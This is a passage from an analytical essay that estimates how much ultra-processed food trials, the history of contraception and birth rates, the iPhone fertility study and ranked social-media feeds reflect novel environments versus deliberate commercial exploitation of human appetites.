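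| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | kcal per gram, without drinks | Daily intake above the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 kcal |
| Ultra-processed, high density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 kcal |
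| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable foods | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 kcal |

Processing alone added about 170 kcal, higher energy density added 630, and more hyperpalatable food added 200. These make a total of 1,000.

The calorie figures fit together only as successive steps. In *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, the nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024) instead takes the 630 kcal to be the gap between the ultra-processed diet that was low in both features and the one that was high in both. That would put the low-density ultra-processed diet 370 kcal above the minimally processed one, and no two of the diets would differ by 170. Hall's account also supports reading the figures as successive steps, since he says that people did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both features.

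Only the 630 kcal difference is clearly different from zero. The 200 kcal difference for hyperpalatability has a P-value of 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 7 per cent of the time if hyperpalatability had no effect. Assuming a simple paired comparison of 18 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 420 kcal. The 170 kcal difference for processing is similarly uncertain, with a P-value of 0.11.

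The total is also surprisingly large, at twice the 508 kcal of the 2019 trial. Testing each diet for one week instead of two explains little of this difference. People in the 2019 trial did eat less of the ultra-processed diet over time, which narrowed the gap between the diets, but the gap was still 459 kcal in the final week, so it was only about 557 in the first. Some of the difference between the trials may be chance.

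The trial ended on 15 August 2025, according to NIDDK's registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. In the Institute of Food Technologists interview *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, Hall says his team has analysed the main outcomes. People still overate on the ultra-processed diet high in both features, and lowering both still prevented it. He gives no new calorie figures, so the shares below rely on the interim ones.

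### Drying, salt and crunch

Exploitation accounts for 200 of the 1,000 kcal if only hyperpalatability counts as exploitation, and 830 if energy density counts too. The same experiment can therefore support either exploitation or novelty as the main explanation, depending on why ultra-processed food is so energy-dense.

Hall attributes the food's calorie density mostly to storage. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day*, he says that manufacturers deliberately remove moisture because dry food keeps longer and bacteria grow less easily in it. Removing the water leaves more calories in each gram. Manufacturers would want crackers to last for months even if density didn't affect how much people ate, so to this extent density is a by-product, like the beer bottle's appeal to beetles.

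But manufacturers may make some foods dry because people like them that way. A potato chip needs to be dry to be crisp, and few people would buy a soggy one that kept equally well. Manufacturers can also preserve food without drying it, as they do with canned soup. Drying saves the cost of shipping water, a reason unrelated to appetite, but for some products crispness may have been the main reason.

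Let *d* be the fraction of the energy-density effect that comes from tuning:

exploitation's share = (200 + 630*d*) / 1,000

The share is 20 per cent if *d* is 0, 41 per cent if *d* is a third, and about 52 per cent if *d* is a half. We can't estimate *d* from Hall's trial, because participants respond to a cracker's density regardless of why the manufacturer dried it. We would need to know why companies chose the moisture content of the products that people actually eat.

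My guess is that *d* is well below a half, because so much dry food has an obvious practical reason for being dry. This is a judgement about food manufacturing, and the trial provides no evidence for or against it.

The 20 per cent is not a firm lower limit either. Some hyperpalatable food, such as ham, is salty partly because salt preserves it. On the other hand, the trial removed only part of the tuning. Even the minimally processed diet got 53 per cent of its calories from hyperpalatable food. A buttered and salted potato can qualify, and it is tuned too, because home cooks add butter and salt to please people. Hall compared a diet that got 74 per cent of its calories from hyperpalatable food with one that got 56 per cent, not with an untuned diet.

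*Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, a trial report from 2025, notes that homemade dishes can also be very palatable and dense in calories. A test of what food companies have added should therefore compare their products with good home cooking at the same price and convenience, a harder standard than plain boiled food.

### The missing diet

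Hall's team did not test an ultra-processed diet with low energy density and more hyperpalatable food. Someone on that diet might eat plenty of salty, buttery vegetables and soup, but few crackers or chips. Without that test, we can't tell whether density and hyperpalatability strengthen each other's effects, which is the interaction the invented town illustrated.

Suppose people on the missing diet, which would be dense but not hyperpalatable, would have eaten 370 kcal a day more than on the minimally processed one. Hyperpalatability would then add 200 kcal a day at either density, with no interaction. If they would have eaten only 170 kcal more, hyperpalatability would have a larger effect in dense food than in light food. If they would have eaten 600 kcal more, its effect would be larger in light food, perhaps because people eating dense food are already close to the most they can eat.

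The 20 per cent figure stays the same in all three cases because it comes from making dense food less hyperpalatable, which Hall's team did test. But the effect of making food less dense but equally hyperpalatable could be anywhere from 400 to 830 kcal in these examples. A government that wanted manufacturers to put more water and vegetables into ready meals, without changing the salt and fat combinations, would need to know roughly where in that range the effect lies.

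### Trials with other foods

If energy density is the main cause, matching it should remove most of the difference in intake between ultra-processed and other diets. A Virginia Tech trial, *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), partly tested this. Researchers gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 two weeks of a diet that was 81 per cent ultra-processed and two weeks of one with no ultra-processed food, and matched the diets for energy density. After each diet, participants ate freely at a buffet, and overall they ate about the same amount both times.

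This result fits the explanation but only weakly supports it. Participants received a fixed number of calories during the two weeks, so the trial tested whether a diet changes how much people eat at a later meal, not how much of each diet they would eat if free to choose. Participants aged 18 to 21 ate more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet, but this finding came from an exploratory comparison of age groups in a small trial and may not replicate.

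Samuel Dicken and his colleagues in Britain ran a longer trial in participants' homes. They delivered food to 55 overweight or obese people, who spent eight weeks on each of two diets, one ultra-processed and one minimally processed. Both diets met British guidelines for healthy eating. Nestle (2025) reports that participants received about 4,000 kcal of food a day and could eat as much of it as they wanted. They lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

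So a diet can be almost entirely ultra-processed without making people gain weight, at least for eight weeks. We can't tell whether participants lost weight because this food was better than what they usually ate or because people in a trial eat more carefully. Hall, one of the trial's authors, told Liebman that the minimally processed diet was also lower in calorie density, which could explain some or all of the difference in weight loss. Another result fits exploitation a little better. *Less processed diet may be more beneficial for weight loss*, a summary of the trial, reports that participants became better at resisting cravings on the minimally processed diet than on the ultra-processed one, even though they were losing more weight, which might have been expected to make them hungrier. But they could see what they were eating, and their beliefs about it may have affected their answers.

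Texture also affects how much people eat, in addition to energy density and hyperpalatability. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people in the Netherlands two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One consisted of foods with textures that people eat slowly, and the other of foods that they eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, and participants liked them equally but ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet. The difference lasted for the full two weeks.

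The fast diet got 33 per cent of its calories from fat, compared with 22 per cent for the slow one. Forde and colleagues found no sign that this caused the difference in intake, but it means the trial did not perfectly isolate texture. A Japanese trial that Nestle describes also suggests that texture affects intake. Its participants ate 813 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing. Yet in Hall's four-diet trial people ate all the diets at about the same speed, so texture probably can't explain his results. Texture seems to be a separate cause that varies with the selection of foods.

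Soft food is hard to classify for the same reason as dry food. Grinding and refining make cheap ingredients easier to use, and they also soften the product. A company might keep the soft texture because the processing is useful, or because customers finish the packet sooner. In the Dutch trial, two ultra-processed diets whose ingredients cost €37 and €36 a day led people to eat very different amounts. Manufacturers could therefore probably make food that people eat more slowly and that is still almost as cheap and convenient. If they avoid doing so because slower eaters buy less, the extra eating counts as exploitation.

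### From a ward to a population

Hall's trials leave out many of the reasons that people overeat outside a hospital. Participants did not pay for their food, shop for it or see advertisements for it. As Hall says in the podcast, these influences could make people eat more even if the meals themselves had no effect. The trials therefore miss exploitation through advertising, as well as the part of abundance that works through low prices and convenience. Julia Belluz, his co-author on the book *Food Intelligence*, recalls a neuroscientist telling her that the problem was less the brownies and pizza than the fact that they are now everywhere. The trials can't test that explanation, because everyone on the ward was given three large meals and a day's supply of snacks.

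A week's extra calories also don't convert directly into pounds of fat. In the Dutch trial, participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, or almost 5,200 kcal less over two weeks. They lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on that diet, but their body weight did not differ between the diets. Over longer periods the body adjusts. Hall told Liebman that as people lose weight, they burn fewer calories and their appetite grows. When they gain weight, they need more energy to maintain and move a larger body. He does not expect the 500 kcal gap from his first trial to stay constant for many weeks.

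The summary of Dicken's trial nevertheless projects that after a year men would lose 13 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 4 per cent on the ultra-processed one, while women would lose 9 and 5 per cent. These projections may be too high, because the trial lasted only eight weeks and growing appetite tends to slow weight loss.

Cutler and his co-authors calculated that Americans' weight gain over two decades required perhaps 100 to 150 extra kcal a day. People on Hall's ward ate 1,000 kcal a day more on one diet than on another. Either the 200 kcal for hyperpalatability or a quarter of the effect of energy density would be more than enough to explain the national gain, if the effect lasted. A feature that causes 20 per cent of overeating on a ward could therefore cause much more or much less than 20 per cent of a country's obesity, depending on how much that feature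 has changed over time and how far people compensate for it.

Evidence on how energy density has changed is limited, but *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction*, a review, reports that the prevalence of foods with more than 2 kcal per gram rose from about 37 per cent in the late 1980s to about 47 per cent in 2018. This makes density a plausible contributor to the rise in obesity, as well as to its present level. But over the same decades ingredients became cheaper, ready-made food became more common and hyperpalatable recipes spread beyond the tobacco-owned brands, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

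The evidence suggests that both novelty and exploitation contribute to obesity, with novelty playing a large part. Cheap, dense, convenient food would probably have made many people obese even if companies had not tuned it for appetite. Tuning seems to add to this, but how much is uncertain, because the measured effect of hyperpalatability is imprecise and nobody knows how far companies made food dense and soft for the effect on eating. The range of 20 to 83 per cent applies to a calorie gap between two diets on a ward. It could be read as exploitation's share of obesity only if advertising, prices and the body's adjustments made no difference to the proportions.

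In 2026 a court in Philadelphia rejected a suit that blamed food companies for one person's ill health. The ruling concerned proof of causation in that person's case and did not decide whether the companies' products contribute to obesity across the population. Even if companies' tuning of their products caused 40 per cent of all obesity, and ending it would prevent a great deal of illness, an obese person who sued would still need evidence about which products he had eaten and what would have happened to him without them.

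## Low fertility: contraception, changed wishes and phones

Evolutionary explanations of low fertility usually begin with contraception. Sex used to lead to children often enough that a separate desire for many of them would have added few births. Modern contraceptives let people have sex without having children, and birth rates fell. If this explanation is complete, low fertility is a case of novelty, specifically of self-directed search.

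The dates don't fit well with the idea that modern contraception caused low fertility. Fertility began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century and across most of western Europe in the late nineteenth, long before the Pill. By the mid-1930s, American women were having only a little over two children each. In *Contraceptive access, fertility and well-being in lower income countries*, Rossi and Valente (2026) describe this history as support for the view that couples could limit births all along and only lacked the wish to.

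Older methods of contraception work better than their reputation suggests. A woman who uses no method has about an 85 per cent chance of becoming pregnant within a year. Estimates are 13 to 22 per cent for couples who rely on withdrawal and 5 to 18 per cent for those who use male condoms. Modern methods can be far more reliable, and an implant lowers the risk to 0.1 per cent. But withdrawal removes about three-quarters of the risk or more and requires no technology. Foragers could have used it too, so something else must have changed to make so many couples want to use it.

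### Means and causes

Contraception can be the means of a decline in births without being its cause. Suppose that women in a country used to have six children each and now have two. With modern contraceptives but their old wishes, they would have had 5.5, and with changed wishes but only the old methods, they would have had three. Without modern contraceptives, fertility would have fallen by three children instead of four, so contraceptives account for a quarter of the decline. Without the change in wishes, it would have fallen by only half a child, so the change in wishes accounts for 87.5 per cent. The shares overlap, as in the invented town.

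If almost every couple in this country uses the Pill, a survey would correctly show that contraception prevents nearly all the missing births, even though three-quarters of the decline would have happened without modern methods.

Researchers can test one part of this by making contraceptives cheaper and measuring births. In rural Burkina Faso, Pascaline Dupas and her colleagues gave randomly chosen women free access to every medical contraceptive at local public health centres for three years. According to Rossi and Valente, free access had no detectable effect on contraceptive use or births. In the comparison group, 62 per cent of women gave birth in that time, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 4 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of that rate. The result was the same among women with an "unmet need" for contraception, meaning they didn't want a pregnancy soon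 but used no method.

The trial shows that price was not what stopped the women from using more contraception. Since their use didn't increase, it can't show how greater use would have affected births. Trials in Ethiopia and Zambia also found no effect on births, but both are weaker evidence. The Ethiopian programme supplied pills and condoms, although most women there preferred injections. In Zambia, women who received vouchers did use more injections, but the researchers counted births only 9 to 13 months later, which left little time for prevented pregnancies to reduce the number of births.

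Two other programmes did reduce births. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, researchers offered free contraception, counselling and transport to women who had recently had a baby. This reduced the proportion who had another baby within two years from 9 to 5 per cent. The trial did not follow the women to the end of their childbearing years, so some may only have delayed their next birth.

The Matlab programme in Bangladesh, which began in 1977, had a more lasting effect. Fertility fell by about 25 per cent within two years compared with neighbouring areas, and later studies found a similar difference in how many children women had over their lives. But Matlab also provided health care for children, and parents who expect their children to survive may want fewer. It also cost about ten times as much as an average family planning programme. Rossi and Valente conclude that there is no strong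 evidence that cheaper and more available contraceptives substantially reduce fertility by themselves in low-income countries.

Contraceptives may have a larger effect where people already want small families. In *Momma's Got the Pill* (2010), the economist Martha Bailey compared American states whose nineteenth-century obscenity laws banned the sale of contraceptives with states whose laws did not. After the Pill went on sale, births to married women fell faster in the states that allowed sales. Bailey concludes that the Pill accelerated the decline in marital fertility after 1960. This is evidence that the Pill was a cause of smaller families as well as a means of having them, though Americans in the 1930s had small families before it existed.

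Taking contraceptives away also has a larger effect than supplying them. Rossi and Valente describe a study in Ghana in which a 10 to 16 per cent cut in supply raised fertility by 7 to 10 per cent, mostly among poor women. In Chile, a gradual fall in the price of the pill had no significant effect on births, but a sudden price rise in 2007 and 2008 increased births by 3.2 per cent. Couples who have relied on modern methods may never have learned the old ones, or may no longer be willing to use them. If modern contraceptives disappeared tomorrow, births would probably rise by much more than the invention of those contraceptives reduced them.

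### Wanted and unwanted births

In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett argued that fertility is high where people want many children and low where they want few. Across 66 low-income countries, the number of children that women called ideal accounted statistically for 91 per cent of the variation in how many they had. He concluded that the way to reduce fertility was to reduce people's desire for children.

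This strong correlation is less decisive than it looks. Rossi and Valente point out that it would be exactly the same if women in every country wanted two fewer children but had as many as before. In most of Pritchett's countries, women were having about one child more than they wanted. An estimated 22 per cent of pregnancies in low-income countries and 37 per cent in middle-income countries end in abortion, which is further evidence that many pregnancies are unwanted.

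Comparing countries at one moment is also a poor way to learn why fertility falls over time. John Bongaarts, in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, cites studies that followed wanted and unwanted births over the years. They attribute between 53 and 74 per cent of the decline to people wanting fewer children, well below Pritchett's estimate of nearly all of it.

Other demographers give changed wishes a much smaller role. Mobolaji Ibitoye, John Casterline and Chenyao Zhang calculated in 2022 that changes in fertility preferences explain less than 10 per cent of the increase in modern contraception in poorer countries. Bongaarts thinks their method underestimates the effect of changed wishes because it relies on asking women whether they want more children. If women marry later and space their births further apart, the proportion who say no can stay the same even while the family size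 they want shrinks.

Their method also assumes that the number of children people want doesn't affect how hard they try to stop at that number. A woman who wants two children and has them by 25 could have half a dozen more before menopause, so she has a much stronger reason to use contraception than a woman who wants seven. Bongaarts therefore prefers the range of 53 to 74 per cent, though he thinks it may be slightly too high because it treats all the extra effort as a result of changed wishes.

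The other 26 to 47 per cent is not simply the effect of contraceptives. Abortion also reduces unwanted births, and without contraceptives some of the births that people stopped wanting would still have happened.

### What changed people's wishes

According to Bongaarts, demographers now roughly agree that fertility falls only if women get more education and fewer children die. As countries develop, children also cost more, because they go to school, and bring in less, because they no longer work in the fields or provide their parents' only support in old age. These changes are forms of novelty, and they can lower fertility even when parents are as attached to their children as ever.

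This account explains the fall from six children to three more easily than the fall from two to one, which has happened in countries where almost all children survive and most women have long been educated. Yong and colleagues propose that competition for status contributes to the later fall. People now live among far more potential rivals than foragers did, in more unequal societies, and they constantly see inflated signs of other people's success. Those who feel they are falling behind may put off having children or concentrate their money on one child. Yong and colleagues make this proposal in a conceptual review and do not estimate how many births such competition prevents.

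Status competition could involve exploitation as well as novelty. A large city gives people more rivals without anyone intending it. But a tutoring company exploits parents if it has learned to frighten them that other children are getting ahead, and adjusts its message to whatever they respond to. If fewer parents then feel able to afford a second child, exploitation is partly responsible for the lower number of births. No available study separates the effect of exploitation from that of novelty.

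*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson, tested whether having fewer children could increase genetic fitness in the long run by helping those children to compete. Parents with two well-educated and prosperous children might, for example, end up with more great-grandchildren than parents with five poor ones. The study used records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had fewer children had descendants with better school results and higher incomes, and the advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. But they did not have more descendants in later generations, and having more children strongly predicted leaving more descendants.

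So at least in twentieth-century Sweden, small families lowered fitness, and by that measure low fertility counts as a failure. The same families did well in income and education, and presumably many of the parents had the number of children they wanted. One country's records can't rule out that small families raise fitness elsewhere, such as in a poor society where many children die and a smaller family might end up with more surviving children. But Sweden's conditions are close to those in which fertility is now lowest.

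People also pick up from others how many children to want. A couple may want two because their friends and the people they admire have two. Someone who puts off parenthood for a career is also more likely to become a teacher or manager whom others copy. Selection presumably favoured copying successful people when they usually had more surviving children than others. Where successful people now have fewer children, copying them makes small families more common.

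Television can speed this up. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared parts of Brazil that the Globo network reached in different years. After Globo arrived, women had fewer births than women in places without it, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Most of the leading female characters in Globo's soap operas had no children or only one.

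Globo surely adjusted its plots to keep people watching, which partly explains the hours they spent in front of the set. The small families on screen are harder to classify. Writers may have preferred childless heroines because a heroine with children has less time for love affairs. In that case, the example the heroines set was a by-product of the effort to hold an audience. Some of the decline in births may still be due to exploitation, because a less engaging programme with the same families would have had a smaller audience and probably a smaller effect.

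### Governments that aimed at births

In the 1970s the Chinese government's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign pressed people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Most of China's fertility decline took place in that decade, before the one-child policy of 1979. Rossi and Valente cite an estimate that the campaign caused about half of the decline. In Colombia, by contrast, the voluntary programme Profamilia accounts for at most 7 per cent of the decline between 1965 and 1993.

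The two estimates come from different methods and cover different lengths of time, so the ratio between them means little. But the contrast fits Rossi and Valente's more general finding that how far births fall seems to depend a good deal on how much programmes add to simple access, from advice and advertising to outright coercion.

The Chinese government was an optimizer aiming for lower fertility, but it was not an exploiter in the sense used here. Couples who had fewer children because officials threatened them were avoiding a real danger, which is what fear is for. The resulting decline therefore counts as novelty, but it should be listed separately because the government planned it. It also conflicts with people's considered wishes in a way that most low fertility doesn't. According to one study of China's policies, exposure to them meant 1.5 fewer children over a lifetime and worse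 mental health in old age.

### The iPhone and AT&T

American fertility began to fall again in 2007. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 dropped from about 69 that year to 54 in 2024. The decline continued after the economy recovered from the recession that began in December 2007, which had seemed an obvious cause. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) try to measure how much of the early decline smartphones caused.

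From June 2007 to February 2011, iPhone buyers in the United States needed a contract with AT&T. The phone was of little use outside AT&T's network, which covered all of South Dakota but none of Montana. Myers and Hooper compared 914 "treated" counties, where AT&T covered more than 90 per cent of the population, with 1,399 "control" counties, where it covered less than 10 per cent, and left out the 794 in between. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the treated counties and 13.8 per cent in the control counties.

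This raw difference exaggerates any effect of the phone because the treated counties were much more urban. On average, 66 per cent of their people lived in urban areas, against 28 per cent in the controls. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. First, they gave more weight to control counties that resembled the treated ones in their urban, Black and Hispanic population shares and in their vote for the Republican candidate in 2008. Second, they used synthetic difference-in-differences, which relies only on birth rates. They weighted the control counties so that their birth rates before the iPhone followed the same trend as those in the treated counties, and attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the phone.

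Matching on characteristics gives a 4.5 per cent reduction in births at ages 15 to 19 and a 3.2 per cent reduction at ages 20 to 24. Matching on trends gives reductions of 8.0 and 6.6 per cent. Myers and Hooper then applied these effects, and the smaller ones for older women, to the whole country. They attribute 33 to 52 per cent of the decline in births between 2007 and 2011 to the iPhone, or 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 women out of a total fall of 6.2.

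News reports sometimes leave out the dates. At its 2011 size, the effect of 2.1 to 3.2 births would be only about 14 to 21 per cent of the whole decline to 2024. It may have grown as phones spread, but the study can't show this, because after February 2011 people in the control counties could buy iPhones too. The study also can't show whether women had fewer children or only had them later, as Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026) notes, and the difference matters a great deal for fitness.

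Women aged 30 to 44 account for a surprising share of the headline figure, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the 2.1 to 3.2 births. Their birth rate rose slightly, to 50.8 per 1,000, but Myers and Hooper estimate that it would have reached 52.2 to 52.6 without the iPhone. These women are about half of the whole group, so about half of that difference counts toward the headline figure. Myers and Hooper advise caution about the results at these ages.

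A placebo test gives reason for caution. If good mobile coverage was associated with falling births for some reason other than smartphones, Verizon's and Sprint's coverage should also appear to reduce births in 2008 and 2009, when neither carrier had the iPhone and their first Android phones had arrived too late to matter. In areas that AT&T did not serve, Verizon coverage made no difference to births at ages 15 to 24, but it was associated with a significant reduction of about 3 to 5 per cent at ages 25 to 39, which smartphones could not have caused. Sprint coverage made no significant difference among teenagers but was associated with a significant reduction of about 3 per cent at ages 20 to 24. The main text of Myers and Hooper's paper describes the Sprint result at ages 20 to 24 as null, while the appendix reports it correctly.

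By 2011 Sprint and Verizon had both sold Android phones for more than a year. Births in Sprint's areas were then about 8 per cent lower among both teenagers and women aged 20 to 24, which Myers and Hooper take as confirmation that smartphones reduce births. Verizon's results fit this less well. Births were about 3 per cent lower among teenagers, a difference that could easily be chance, and no lower at ages 20 to 24, although Verizon's first Android phone had a marketing campaign of roughly $100 million.

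### City and country

The most serious objection is that births in cities were going to fall faster anyway. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026) cites official figures showing that fertility fell by 18 per cent in large metropolitan counties between 2007 and 2017, against 12 per cent in rural ones. Very few places were both urban and outside AT&T's network. When Myers and Hooper match counties on their characteristics, they have to give these few so much weight that the 1,399 control counties provide only as much information as 77 would.

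This method also fails a test that Myers and Hooper ran on it. They pretended that the iPhone had arrived in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006 and estimated its effects, which should have been zero. In five of the six age groups, the largest false effect was bigger than the real estimate for 2008. Matching on trends did better, with false effects close to zero overall, so Myers and Hooper trust it more.

Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, replies that testing made-up earlier launch dates for the phone can't reveal a problem that began in 2008. The housing crash hit cities especially hard. If it reduced births more in cities than in the countryside, the timing would make that gap look like an effect of the iPhone, however well the earlier trends matched. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts things a phone shouldn't affect, such as foreclosures. If it does, the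 recession is the more likely explanation.

Myers told CBS News that she wanted to check whether the crisis had simply hit AT&T's areas harder. The paper adjusts for unemployment, poverty, income and house prices in each county, and one version of the analysis compares counties only with others in the same state and year. These adjustments help if a given rise in unemployment affects births equally in town and country, which Dowd doubts. In a comment under Dowd's essay, a co-author of the paper promises a revision and describes further checks as reassuring. These checks include allowing for separate trends by population density, using more years before 2007, and looking for false effects of urban living within the control counties.

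One of Myers and Hooper's tests bears on this objection, although they ran it to exclude people who could have bought early Android phones. They dropped every county with substantial T-Mobile coverage, which removed most of the urban treated counties and left 369 that were more rural. The estimated reduction was then between 4 and 5 per cent for teenagers and just under 4 per cent at ages 20 to 24, about half of what the same method gives for all the treated counties. The estimate may have shrunk because fewer people in rural areas bought iPhones, but it would also shrink if part of the original effect came from cities rather than phones.

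Few people owned iPhones at first. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) puts subscribers at 1.6 per cent of American adults in 2008, 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. Myers and Hooper answer that a phone also affects its owner's friends. If two people stay in, a party may not happen, and couples who would have met there never do. They estimate that by May 2011 about 14 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 in AT&T's areas had iPhones. If people paired at random, 27 per cent of couples would include at least one iPhone owner.

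To produce the county-level results for 2011, the phone would then have to reduce births among those couples by 14 to 37 per cent, depending on the method. For teenagers the figure is 40 to 56 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because most babies born in 2011 were conceived in 2010, when fewer people had iPhones. It is hard to believe that a device that had been on sale for three years had effects this large.

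The pattern across groups is also puzzling. The estimated reduction was nearly the same for married and unmarried women, and for first and later births, but if phones lower fertility by keeping people from meeting, they should mostly affect those who don't yet have a partner. Among Black women there was no reduction. A modest effect on young women seems possible, but the study gives little reason to believe that phones caused a third or a half of the decline.

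### What an iPhone could do in 2008

If the effect is real, it could come from either novelty or exploitation. People might have stayed in because a pocket computer is useful and entertaining, or because companies had tuned what was on it to hold their attention. In ProMarket, a website about economics and competition, a co-author of the study leans towards tuning, describing the phone as "engineered to hold your attention", but also writes that it reduced births "by accident". Both can be true, since companies could prevent births by tuning a phone's contents without wanting fewer babies.

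That description fits phones of the 2020s better than those in the study. Dowd lists what phone owners had at each stage, and adding nine months to the date of each change gives the earliest births it could have affected. The date for notifications is when Apple released the software that allowed them.

| Date | What changed | Earliest births it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | The iPhone goes on sale with a browser, email, maps and YouTube, on a very slow network | Spring 2008 |
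| July 2008 | The App Store opens | Spring 2009 |
| June 2009 | Outside apps can send notifications to a phone that is not using them | Spring 2010 |
| October 2010 | Instagram launches, showing the newest posts first | Summer 2011 |
| July 2011 | Snapchat launches | Spring 2012, after the study ends |

Myers and Hooper also ran their analysis on births up to 2009 only. They found reductions of about 6 per cent for teenagers and 4 per cent at ages 20 to 24, more than half of the average effect over the full period. Nearly all of these babies were conceived before other companies' apps could send notifications to an iPhone, so social media notifications can't have caused this part of the effect. Either it came from the phone's novelty, such as being able to go online anywhere, or the phone didn't cause it. Dowd thinks that such a large effect so early is a sign that the phone wasn't the cause.

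Facebook had been selecting and ranking the stories in its News Feed since 2006, while Twitter and Instagram showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016. People could already see Facebook's feed on a computer in any county with an internet connection, and AT&T coverage let them carry it around. If that reduced births, the effect may have needed both a ranked feed and a portable screen.

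Pornography may also be a form of exploitation, since its producers choose what to show by what arouses people. As a share of all American searches, Google searches for "porn" more than doubled between 2007 and 2011. But Myers and Hooper could not link this national trend to AT&T's network, which was at first too slow for much video. People could also already watch pornography on a home computer.

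It's also unclear whether teenagers were having less sex. In a national survey, the proportion of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month stayed at about a quarter between 2002 and the late 2010s. Over the same period, among those who had ever had sex, the proportion who used contraception the last time they did rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Dowd cites research that attributes most of the fall in teenage births between 2007 and 2012 to better use of contraception. Phones could have contributed by making information about contraception easier to find in private. But teenagers would then have been looking for it themselves, and the explanation would still be contraception and the wish to use it.

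Later evidence covers years when phones were faster and their contents more carefully tuned. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) models people as dividing their social time between many shallow connections, which digital technology makes almost effortless, and a few deep ones, which lead to partnerships and children. In the model, holding the relative price of phones at its 2007 level removes 43 per cent of the American fertility decline between 2007 and 2024. This figure depends on the assumption that shallow connections displace deep ones.

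They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the model. They used rugged terrain to predict which counties would get less coverage, because hills and mountains make mobile networks harder to build. Ten percentage points more 4G coverage led to a fall in teenage birth rates between 2003 and 2018 that was 9.8 percentage points larger. This method works only if ruggedness affects births through the network alone, and rugged counties may differ from flat ones in other ways, including how rural they are. Neither result separates the effects of tuning from those of novelty, because a cheaper phone or a better signal gives people the device and everything that companies have tuned on it at once. No study of births has yet compared people who have ranked feeds with people who have the same phones without them.

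Whatever that comparison showed, tuned phones could explain only the latest part of the decline. In 2007, 32 of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already had too few births to replace their populations. White American women had about seven children each in 1800, while American women as a whole had 2.12 in 2007 and 1.62 in 2023. Even if tuned phones had caused the entire fall since 2007, they would account for less than a tenth of the fall since 1800.

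## Compulsive media use: the medium and the ranking system

Researchers have compared how much time people spend on apps with and without ranked feeds, which they have not been able to do in the same way for births. In a ranked feed, software selects and orders posts by predicting which ones will hold a user's attention. Ranking therefore counts as exploitation, even when nobody at the company knows why a particular video holds attention. The phone, the friends who post on the app and the free video count as novelty because they could all exist without ranking.

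Discussions of compulsive use often run several quantities together. Suppose that a woman spends 100 minutes a day on an app. If she could decide in advance, she would choose 70. If the company showed her the newest posts first instead of ranking them, she would spend 80. Her 100 minutes might then divide as follows:

| | Minutes she endorses | Minutes she would rather cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
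| Would spend without ranking | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Added by ranking | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A study of self-control tries to measure the 30 minutes she would rather cut, and a removal test measures the 20 that ranking adds. Judged by her own wishes, exploitation accounts for only 10 minutes of failure, which are the minutes that ranking adds and she regrets. She would waste another 20 minutes on the app even without ranking. She is glad of the other 10 minutes that ranking adds, perhaps because it found her a good knitting video.

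### What the 31 per cent measures

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best-known estimate of overuse. In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper defines addiction as habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

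To measure habit formation, the economists paid a randomly chosen group for three weeks to use the apps less, at $2.50 for each hour cut. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Part of the reduction had become a habit, because after the payments stopped the group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three.

To measure self-control problems, they gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who were content with their use would have had little reason to restrict it.

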